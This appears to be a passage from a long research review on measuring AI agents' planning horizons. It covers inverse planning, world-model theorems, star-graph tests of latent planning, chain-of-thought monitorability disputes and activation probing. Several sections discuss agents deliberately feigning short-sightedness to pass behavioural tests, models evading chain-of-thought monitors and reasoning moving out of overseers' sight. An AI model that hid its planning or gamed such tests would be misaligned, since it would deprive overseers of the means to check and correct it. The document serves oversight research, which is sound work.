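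Economists face the same problem when they estimate how patient people and firms are. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that choices don't identify the discount factor unless the researcher restricts either the payoffs or how one situation leads to the next. A common solution is to find something that changes future payoffs without changing current ones. The Vienna surcharge is an example, because it doesn't change today's fares.

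*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that this narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to one. For example, suppose a change adds 1 to the payoff after one step and subtracts 1 after two steps. Its present value is $\gamma - \gamma^2$, which is 0.21 for both $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, so agents with these discount factors respond identically. The A/B test avoids this source of ambiguity by putting B's whole payoff at one date.

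A more complicated discounting rule requires more variation to estimate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies agents that apply one discount to any delay and another to each further step. Researchers need at least two suitable restrictions to estimate both discounts.

### Fitting planners with limited foresight

Another approach is to list the plausible kinds of planner and calculate how likely each would be to produce the observed actions. Evans and colleagues did this for agents walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal. Their program estimated the agents' preferences, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error together.

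In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop near the end and stops there. If it had simply wanted donuts, it could have gone to a closer branch. A program that infers preferences from choices concludes that the agent either chooses very erratically or didn't foresee its own temptation, in which case it must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist donuts up close. In another example, an agent chose donuts on two occasions out of three, and the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that it preferred donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations for similar walks, they also rated temptation highest.

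An agent that takes a longer route that bypasses a donut shop may be protecting itself from temptation, or it may be heading for a noodle shop that it doesn't know is closed. The route alone can't show which explanation is right, because that depends on what the agent believes.

Evans and colleagues varied how agents value the future. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) instead models agents that search a limited amount, act on what they have found, and then search again. The mistakes of such agents are evidence about their goals and how far ahead they looked. If the traveller's agent goes back to change the Friday flight once it discovers the overspend, it evidently cares about the €900 limit and didn't foresee the surcharge. An agent indifferent to the limit would have carried on. Backtracking can therefore help an observer distinguish a short-sighted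 agent from an indifferent one without changing the payoffs.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) comes closer to measuring a decision horizon. It defines an agent's budget as how long the agent searches before acting, and estimates budgets and goals together, including for maze-navigating agents that cut their search short. Chen and colleagues used a related tool when they fitted a model of human play to language models' board-game moves.

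These methods can only choose among the planners on their list, so they match an agent that plans in some other way to the closest one. The horizon that works best may also be too short. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better estimates of the rewards, because this reduces the same overfitting that Jiang and colleagues found in planners with little data. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu recommend estimating the horizon along with the rewards instead of fixing it in advance.

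An agent's choices are also harder to interpret when it learns during the test, as a language model may in an unfamiliar game. Its early moves may be poor because it hasn't yet understood the rules. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives methods with guarantees for some agents that improve over time, and proves that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

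### What success at long goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead assume the agent's goals are known and infer from its behaviour what it must have learned about its environment. They conclude that an agent competent at goals with many stages must have learned a world model, meaning the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. An observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

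The environment must have finitely many situations and at least two actions. The agent can see its situation fully, can get from any situation to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. It takes a goal as input and follows a fixed rule without randomness. A goal is one or more alternative sequences of sub-goals, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ is the recovered estimate, then for $n > 1$

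$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.33 at depth 6, 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. At depth 501, even an agent whose success rate falls 90% short of the best possible ($\delta = 0.9$) must have learned the probability to within 0.1.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a hotel's website accepts a booking on 35% of attempts. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways, by making 20 attempts of which at most $r$ succeed or 20 of which more than $r$ succeed. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The observer repeats this with increasing values of $r$. A perfect agent bets on "more than $r$" up to $r = 6$ and on "at most $r$" from $r = 7$, because seven is the median number of successes. From the switch, the observer can infer that the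 probability is about 7/20. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens the error.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

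Myopic agents are an exception. They are optimal only for goals that they must reach immediately after their first action, and nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from their choices. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a myopic agent that behaves optimally whatever those probabilities are.

Language-model agents usually choose with some randomness and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that picks its bets by tossing a coin can still do half as well as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough when the agent doesn't randomise.

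Goal depth in the theorem counts the stages an agent completes, so it is closer to a task horizon than to a decision horizon and does not measure planning depth. Richens and colleagues say their result establishes that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. In Cifuentes's proof for partly hidden environments, the best agent reasons once, to choose its bet, and then moves at random until it has completed all the stages. This works because the goals have no deadline, and he notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

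More direct access to an agent makes it easier to extract its world model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers one from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the long-run reward from each action. For a simulated two-jointed arm trained on only four goals, the recovered model was good enough to train a nearly optimal controller for three new goals. Agents that earned more reward contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. Most language-model agents don't produce Q-values, so an overseer would need a substitute.

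### Designing a behavioural test

A test can reveal a decision horizon only if planners of different depths would choose differently. The choice between Friday and Saturday shows whether a planner looks ahead as far as the sixth booking, so it locates the horizon only roughly. Testers can locate it more precisely by combining several items and calculating in advance what planners of each depth would choose. In the following pair, option A always gives a reward of 1 immediately.

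| B's payoffs now, and after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Looks 0 steps ahead | Looks 1 step ahead | Looks 2 steps ahead | Looks 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, −3, 5 | A | B | A | B |
| 0, 0, 2, 0 | A | A | B | B |

If the agent doesn't discount, each depth gives a different pair of answers. But an agent that looks three steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.6 values the first B at 1.2 and the second at 0.72, so it answers B and then A, just like an agent that looks one step ahead. Raising the payoff of 2 in the second row to 4 distinguishes them, because the discounting agent now values it at 1.44 and switches to B. Testers therefore need to vary payoffs and delays as well as depth. To check for indifference, they should also include items with a near payoff that the agent would take if it valued the payoff at all.

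An agent that always chose B would look like a three-step planner on this pair. Giving B payoffs of 0, 2, 0 and −3 would distinguish the two, because a three-step planner would then reject B. Similarly, if training might have taught the agent simply to avoid the cheapest first flight, the test should include some trips where that flight is the right choice.

A shortcut can also be more sophisticated than a fixed habit. *Depth or Description?* (2026) studies agents that decide which questions to ask before acting. Looking several questions ahead helps when the answers are useful only in combination, for example when a diagnosis depends on whether two test results agree. Neither result is informative by itself, so an agent that scores each question by what it reveals about the diagnosis has no reason to ask either. But an agent that scored questions by what they revealed about a well-chosen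 hidden variable nearly matched full lookahead while considering one question at a time. How far ahead an agent needs to look therefore depends partly on how it represents the task. Testers should run the best one-step rules they can devise on their own test and discard the items those rules solve.

Recall is harder to rule out, because a model may have seen a similar puzzle in training and remember the answer. New maps and newly invented rules make this less likely. Testers can also present the same item twice, changing only one distant payoff. An agent that remembers an answer will tend to repeat it, while one that looks far enough ahead should change its choice when the new payoff makes another option better. If an agent changes its choices this way across many unfamiliar items, and no one-step rule can produce the same choices, testers have good evidence that it took the distant payoff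 into account.

An agent that deliberately acts short-sighted can still pass all of these checks. Testers can disguise the test as ordinary work, so that the agent has to give up payoffs it wants whenever it might be under observation to keep up the pretence. This works only if the agent can't recognise the disguise and doesn't expect a larger reward later for seeming harmless. If the overseer can't be sure of both conditions, they need evidence other than the agent's choices, such as its activations.

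## Tests of planning without written reasoning

An agent that can reason without a limit may reach the same choice in many ways, which is partly why its choices reveal so little about its planning. Researchers can rule out some of those ways by giving a model a puzzle that it can solve only by looking ahead and requiring an immediate answer. A correct answer then has to come from the model's activations, so these tests measure the latent horizon.

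### The star-graph puzzle

The path-finding puzzle of Xu and colleagues uses a star graph, whose $k$ branches are chains of $m$ nodes each. The model gets the list of links, the centre and the target, and must name the first node on the target's branch. Suppose there are three branches of three nodes, the centre is 7, the target is 8, and the links come in this order:

$$1\to8,\quad 7\to3,\quad 9\to4,\quad 5\to1,\quad 7\to2,\quad 6\to0,\quad 2\to9,\quad 7\to5,\quad 3\to6$$

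The only link into 8 comes from 1, the only link into 1 comes from 5, and 5 is joined to the centre, so the answer is 5.

The links near the centre don't show which of the candidates, 2, 3 and 5, leads to the target. Each has one link in, one link out and two more nodes after it. The links are listed in random order, so a candidate's place in the list doesn't help. The target, 8, is linked only to 1, which isn't a candidate. Until the model connects 8 to 5 through 1, it can only guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

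Xu and colleagues use branches of at least three nodes. In a two-node branch, the node next to the target would be the answer, so a model could pass the test by copying it. They ask only for the first node because a model that has it can find the rest of the path by following one link at a time.

A "step" here is one link between the centre and the target. It is much simpler than a step in the Lisbon trip, where the agent has to choose among hotels and add up prices. Working backwards through a star graph involves no choices, since only one link leads into each node. A seven-step puzzle may also take fewer than seven rounds of computation, because a network can join steps in pairs.

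### Complete failure, then fifteen steps

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the puzzle in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), and reported that transformers trained in the ordinary way failed it completely. Their models had to write the whole path. In training, a model is given the correct path so far and predicts the next node, so it can find every node after the first by following a single link from the one before. The models learned this shortcut and never learned to find the first node, which is the only one that takes planning. According to Xu and colleagues, the 2024 experiments didn't include the short branches on which a model might have succeeded.

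A year later, Saparov and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Transformers struggle to learn to search* (2025). After training on a mix of easy and hard problems, their small transformers looked at least 15 steps ahead, almost without error. A model could learn to look two or three steps ahead on the easy problems and then repeat the same operation on the harder ones.

So a transformer can hold a deep search procedure. In April 2026, Xu and colleagues asked whether a model could find such a procedure without easier problems to build on.

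### Training at one depth only

The researchers took a fresh copy of each model, trained it on puzzles with branches of three nodes, and tested it on new graphs of the same depth. If the copy passed, they went back to the original model and trained another copy on branches of four, and so on. Each copy trained on only one depth and received feedback only on its final answer.

A model passed a depth if it beat guessing, on at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10), by a margin that luck would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. For example, with 1,000 test puzzles and two branches, a model would need to get about 57% right. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model passed.

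| Model | Training or prompting | Deepest puzzles passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch at one depth | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned at one depth | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned at one depth | 5 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Tested on deeper puzzles than they trained on | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |
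| Models trained to write out the steps | Reasoning allowed | 20, the most tested |

Moving from a tiny transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps of planning depth. Scale helped far more with breadth, the number of branches a model could handle. The tiny transformer couldn't handle ten branches at any depth, whereas Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, perfectly solved puzzles with ten branches of three nodes. But Qwen failed at every branch count when the branches had four nodes. Graph size can't have been the obstacle, because Qwen could solve a graph of 31 nodes but not one of nine.

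Models also failed abruptly, going from near-perfect scores at one depth to guessing at the next. Giving the small transformer more layers, more width or more attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens) didn't change its limit. More training data didn't help the open-weight language models either, though the cost of OpenAI's fine-tuning service kept Xu and colleagues from trying this at scale on GPT-4o.

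### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

In training, a model first learned to name any node next to the centre, which gets the right answer one time in $k$. It then either learned the whole strategy and became almost perfect, or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones.

The second stage is hard because learning only part of the strategy doesn't improve the network's answers, so training has nothing to reinforce. In the example above, a network that has learned to go from 8 back to 1, but no further, still has no basis for choosing 5 over 2 or 3. The longer the branch, the more of the computation the network must learn before its answers improve. Shallow puzzles avoid this problem by rewarding the short version of the strategy first.

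Some models could solve deeper puzzles than any they could learn from directly, because carrying out a strategy was easier than finding it. Their accuracy fell as the puzzles got deeper. Many of their wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, such as 1 instead of 5 in the example. These made up 95% of all errors for Qwen 2.5-7B.

Xu and colleagues take such errors as a sign that the model has found the right branch but can't finish. We'd also expect these errors from a model that works backward from the target and stops early, since its path is on the right branch from the start. An agent can't use a backward path that stops early, because it hasn't reached the move the agent must make now.

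The small transformer's attention, which determines how much each token position draws on the others, fits this account. The model spread its attention about evenly over the branches when it failed, but concentrated it on the links between the target and the centre when it succeeded with three or more branches. With two branches, its attention stayed even whether it succeeded or failed, perhaps because it can follow one branch forward and pick the other by elimination. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention shows which positions a network draws on but not how it uses the information.

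When training included the backward walk as text, models needed only 20 training updates to reach twenty steps. Xu and colleagues then trained the small transformer to do the walk while writing down less and less of it, until it wrote nothing. It then solved six-step puzzles perfectly, twice the depth it had discovered on its own, but only when the puzzles had two branches. A developer who trains a model to keep its reasoning short might unintentionally extend its latent horizon in the same way.

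Models may be able to plan further on real tasks than these ceilings suggest. That would weaken the argument of Xu and colleagues that, if latent planning is this shallow in general, models will have to write down their complex plans, where overseers can read them. The ceiling of five comes from a kind of training that no developer uses. Ordinary training data contains easy and hard versions of many problems, which makes it closer to the data that Saparov and colleagues used to reach 15. Real tasks also offer hints that a star graph is designed to lack.

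The better evidence for Xu and colleagues' view comes from the models they didn't train on the puzzle. Ordinary training had already given these models a mixture of easy and hard problems, but without examples they reached only three to five steps. GPT-5.4 went only one step further than GPT-4o, despite being much more capable overall. So ordinary training hadn't given these models a deep search procedure they could readily apply to a new graph. They may still have deeper procedures for kinds of problems they have met more often.

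### Maths problems answered at once

Star graphs measure depth precisely, but few people need to solve them. A broader measure is the difficulty, expressed as human working time, of the problems a model can solve with no reasoning tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, used METR's method to estimate models' 50% task horizons on fairly easy mathematics problems answered without reasoning tokens.

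The answer for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 3.5 minutes. In the post, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt also reports that the figure had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would reach about nine minutes in another year. Greenblatt fitted the trend only to Anthropic's leading models and left out DeepSeek-V3, which was barely at the frontier when it came out.

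Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, to estimate how long each problem would take the median entrant in the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. He did not time any people, but he thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable. If they are all too high by the same factor, the 3.5 minutes is also too high, but the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with difficulty would distort both.

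Some models do better when the prompt repeats the problem so that it appears five times, and Greenblatt used those higher scores. The repeats add no sequential depth, but they give the model more token positions to work in parallel. Filler tokens can help too. In an earlier post, Redwood Research described this as a very basic ability to manage one's own thinking without writing, and traced it back to at least Claude 3 Opus. The gain may come entirely from arithmetic, which can limit a model even on problems where people find other parts harder.

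The 3.5 minutes can't be converted into a latent horizon, because a problem that takes a person three minutes may need many dependent steps, one long multiplication, or a formula the model remembers. The trend does show that models can solve a growing range of problems without written working, at least in mathematics.

### Why models need to write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) measures two things that bear on how much an overseer can learn from a model's chain of thought (CoT). No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability is how far it can change what it writes in its chain of thought. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

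A better base model and some changes of architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. A base model is the network after its first and largest phase of training, on a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could make the chain of thought more controllable, and so could training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls measures of unwritten reasoning and of controllability imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Greater control doesn't by itself mean evasion, and Inc. Russia reports that in separate trials the more controllable models were no better at getting past monitors.

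OpenAI judges base models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Lower perplexity plausibly goes along with greater latent ability, because much text gives a result, such as the total on an invoice, without the working. A model can predict that result only by recalling it or by computing it within the forward pass. Training a model to predict better therefore puts some pressure on it to compute more before it writes.

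OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity on the company's main test set as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says it has since fallen below 0.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that most of the progress came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If latent ability depends on perplexity, OpenAI's models should have gained much of that ability in this recent period. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the star-graph study, came early in the period, so its seven-step result may already be out of date.

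This inference depends on perplexity, which changes with the test data and with how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI also says the amount of test data here is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Architecture became a public issue in September 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Safety researchers worried that part of the model's reasoning would no longer be in words (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited how much looping it used.

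That reply seems to concede that Astra loops to some extent, so the disagreement is about how much. The Information likened the design to one by Geiping and colleagues, according to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Their model can repeat a block of layers as many times as a user asks, which lets it reason at length without writing. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's implies far less looping. The two accounts are compatible only if Astra has the same kind of loop and OpenAI runs it just a few times. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's comparison because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

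Even doubling a model's depth might not improve its planning much. Extra layers didn't help the small transformer in the star-graph study, because it lacked a strategy. Looping might suit star graphs better than extra layers, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's training made use of this.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, thinks it is wrong to blame looping for shorter written reasoning. He argues that a loop adds computation before the next token, as any ordinary layer does. This extra computation may let a model write fewer steps, but a developer would get the same effect by building a larger model. Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and that nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. He thinks stronger models write less mainly because they make fewer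 mistakes and so spend less text correcting them.

The comparison with Sol shows that looping isn't special, but not that a shorter chain of thought leaves nothing out. A chain of thought may be shorter because the model makes fewer false starts, in which case an overseer loses little, or because the model has moved some of its planning into its activations, in which case the overseer loses that part of the plan. An overseer can't distinguish these cases by counting tokens. Raschka was writing two months before OpenAI's study, which Pachocki co-authored. The study lists architecture among the things that can improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which makes it harder to dismiss architecture in general but doesn't show how much of the change in Astra comes from looping.

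OpenAI doesn't dispute that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, says that models of Astra's class could evade OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. From this it infers that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Those are the tasks we would expect a model with a limited latent horizon to complete without writing, and there will be more of them if that horizon grows.

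The critics object to the trend away from readable reasoning as much as to the model itself. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that people on both sides helped write a 2025 paper warning that readable reasoning might not last. That paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to report such changes. Redwood Research now wants outside experts to see the unredacted results of companies' own experiments and to run further experiments on how monitorability varies with architecture and training. The experts would review internal prototypes as well as released models and report to the public, perhaps every six months.

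The star-graph puzzle would fit naturally into such a review. There appear to be no published results on it for any model newer than GPT-5.4, which leaves out Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. The experiment is easy to run for anyone who can switch off a model's reasoning. A result well beyond eight steps would mean the latent horizon had grown since the spring of 2026. To learn whether looping was responsible, OpenAI would have to run the puzzle on two versions of a model that differ only in the number of loops.

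## What internal activations encode about later text

A correct answer to a seven-step puzzle, given with reasoning switched off, doesn't show when the model worked it out or whether it had prepared anything beyond the next word. To find out, researchers record a model's activations partway through a text and try to predict the rest of the text from them. Papers often describe the distance over which these predictions succeed as a planning horizon. That distance is only indirect evidence about the latent horizon, because later text can be predictable for reasons unrelated to planning.

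### How a probe works

To probe the trip agent, researchers could run it on several thousand trips and save one layer's activations when it chose the first flight. They would label each set of activations with a later outcome, such as which Vienna hotel the agent booked. They would then train a probe, usually a single linear formula or a very small network, to predict the label from the activations. Training changes the probe's weights but not the agent's. Finally, they would test the probe on trips they had left out of training.

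If the agent books the same hotel on 75% of those trips, a probe that predicts the right hotel 80% of the time would do only slightly better than always guessing that hotel. The right hotel may also be predictable from the prompt alone, for instance if the agent always picks the one nearest an address the traveller mentioned.

Activations are a fixed function of the text so far, so they can't hold information about the future that the text lacks. But they can hold the results of computations on that text, which a simple probe can read even when it couldn't compute them from the text itself. A probe's accuracy is therefore most informative when an equally simple probe, given only the text, does much worse.

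Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that a more powerful probe makes accuracy harder to interpret, because the probe may learn to do the computation itself. Probes can also find information that the model never uses, according to *Internal Planning in Language Models*. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be in another layer, spread over several tokens, or in a form too complicated for the probe to read. The distance ahead at which a probe can predict text may therefore be longer or shorter than the model's latent horizon.

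### A model that only counts

Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, adding two to the latest number each time. While it processes the 4, its activations must represent that number so that it can write 6. A probe can learn that 8 comes two numbers after 4, and that 104 comes fifty numbers after it. The probe would be right every time, at any distance, but it would be doing the lookahead itself, because the model never computes anything past the next number.

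Ordinary text is less regular, but it raises the same problem. A letter that opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" will probably close with "Yours faithfully". If a model's activations encode that it is writing a formal letter, a probe can predict the closing words pages in advance, whether or not the model has planned them.

Successfully predicting later text from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model planned that text. This is the central objection to treating decodable text as planned text, though it leaves open whether models plan. Researchers need a way to tell whether the model did any computation specifically to help produce later tokens.

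### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues predicted tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations for why such predictions succeed. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token, because it will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, which applies to the counting model, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later.

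Training can produce pre-caching even though a model predicts one token at a time. Later positions use the activations of earlier ones, so an error at token 50 can change what the model learns to compute at token 20. Wu and colleagues prevented this with a procedure they call myopic training. Later positions could still use earlier activations, but training never adjusted the earlier computation to improve a later prediction. If a model does much worse after myopic training than after ordinary training, the ordinary version must depend on pre-caching. They call this difference in performance the myopia gap.

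They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position $n$, a small transformer received a random number $x_n$ and a signal telling it which of two outputs to give:

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Neither output at position $n$ uses $\sin(10x_n)$, but any of the next ten outputs might. A two-layer model can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up the last ten sines in its second. Without pre-caching, it has to compute all ten sines at once in the second layer, which is much harder.

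The ordinary model learned to pre-cache. Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from its first layer's output at position $n$. The probes could not have computed the sine from $x_n$, because $\sin(10x)$ has almost no linear relationship with $x$. With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 after myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. The model pre-cached even with $p = 0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that no later position will use a given sine.

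Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, both ways. Its prediction loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier activations. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there were few earlier activations to read, and then fell behind.

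In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. Wu and colleagues didn't train these models from scratch, so some of the gap may come from disrupting what the models had already learned. The results suggest that pre-caching becomes more important with scale, but we can't extrapolate them to current agents, because the training texts were only 64 tokens long and today's leading models are far larger.

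Even clear pre-caching shows only preparation, since the transformer that stores a sine hasn't compared one future with another.

### Twelve tasks and three predictions

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* applied a probe called Tele-Lens to models' activations throughout their chains of thought. Besides the next eight tokens, the researchers tried to predict the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. The probe is an adapter, a small network that transforms an activation $h$ into something the model's own output stage can read:

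$$\tilde h = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((h + e_\delta)A\big)B$$

The term $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead the adapter should predict. The matrix $A$ compresses the activation to 256 numbers (from 5,120 in the larger model), GeLU is a standard nonlinear function, and $B$ expands the result to the activation's original width. The model's output matrix, which the researchers left unchanged, then converts $\tilde h$ into a probability for every token. To predict the final answer, they removed $e_\delta$, and to predict length, they replaced the output matrix with a formula that gives a number. They trained a separate adapter for each target and each layer.

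The researchers tested two models on twelve tasks. One was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model's chains of thought were about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's and much more regular, so the researchers treated it as an upper bound on how much planning the tasks would elicit.

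| Kind of task | Tasks | When the final answer becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit step-by-step procedures | Parity, Cycle (is there a route between two points?), Subsum (the largest sum without using neighbouring numbers) | At the end, after near-chance results early on |
| Maths and logic | GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR, Zebra | Mostly towards the end |
| Knowledge and reading | CSQA, MMLU, QuALITY, GPQA | A rough signal early on, clearest for CSQA and MMLU |

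The clearest result comes from a parity task, in which the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence and counts through the sequence in writing. The probe's score stayed between 49% and 52% until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. With one digit left to count, the activations gave no usable sign of the answer, although the whole sequence was in the prompt.

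This is good evidence that the models hadn't computed the answer in advance, and it fits Qwen3-32B's chance-level accuracy on Parity with reasoning switched off. It is weaker evidence that they had no plan. A person who decides to add up a restaurant bill has a plan but doesn't know the total. A model could similarly have had a plan to count every digit without having computed the result.

Predicting later tokens should help to detect a plan of that kind, but the counting objection applies here. The smaller model's tokens were predictable well ahead only on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where its reasoning repeats a fixed pattern. On Parity, then, the model appears to look far ahead when we predict its next words, but only a short way ahead when we predict its answer. This repetition can explain both results without any planning.

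Length predictions have a similar weakness. Dong and colleagues (2025), according to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that early hidden states predict a response's reasoning steps and other key attributes with high correlation. Tele-Lens also predicted length well on Parity and Subsum, but on those tasks a longer input leads to longer reasoning, so the activations only needed to register the length of the question. On Cycle, reasoning length depends on the route between the two points, which the model can't easily see from the input, and the predictions were poor. They were also unreliable on most other tasks. Before we call an attribute planned, we need to know how well the question alone predicts it. (Whether a model can forecast its own length when asked is a separate matter.)

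The early signal on knowledge questions seems to be a rough first guess at the answer. On almost every task, the probe's best early guesses were less accurate than Qwen3-32B's answers with reasoning switched off. Part of the gap could come from the probe, which may read the activations less well than the model's later layers do.

The signal is still useful for identifying easy questions. The researchers had Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning, then skip the rest if the probe's confidence was already high. The model skipped 16.2% of its chains of thought on CSQA, 12.4% on MMLU and none on Parity, and average accuracy across the twelve tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. So some answers are available before most of the reasoning is written, and an overseer shouldn't assume that the reasoning produced them.

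### Measuring shared information

The researchers behind *Internal Planning in Language Models* object to accuracy as a measure because it depends on the probe's size, its training data and the difficulty of the target. They measured mutual information instead, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

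Activations contain too many numbers for a direct calculation, so the researchers trained a compressor to summarise each set of activations as one code from a fixed list. They made one code for everything the model computed while reading the prompt and another for its final-layer state at a later token, then counted how often each pair occurred together. Because compression discards information, they compare results only within a task and don't treat the figures as a direct measure of planning.

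The shared information extended further ahead in some tasks than in others. In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path from a start node to a goal, it stayed high along the whole path. On short paths, the activations from the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, which is also the natural way to solve a star graph.

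Each path-finding puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations also held information about the other. On short paths, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On long paths, where the model's accuracy was only 60%, the ratio was 1.45. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio to 1.82 and accuracy to 85% on long paths, but improved neither on short paths.

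These traces show that the model had processed both correct paths, including the one it didn't write, but they don't show that it compared them. A model working backwards from the goal would reach both correct paths before choosing either, and would never reach the decoy. The two answers were also equally good, so comparing them would have served no purpose.

Mutual information doesn't remove the counting objection either. Suppose the counting model starts from one of eight equally likely numbers. Its first activations share $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits with its state one number later, and also with its state a hundred numbers later. The path-finding result is more convincing because the nodes have random labels and the model has to combine several links to determine which nodes come next.

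### Reading the next paragraph

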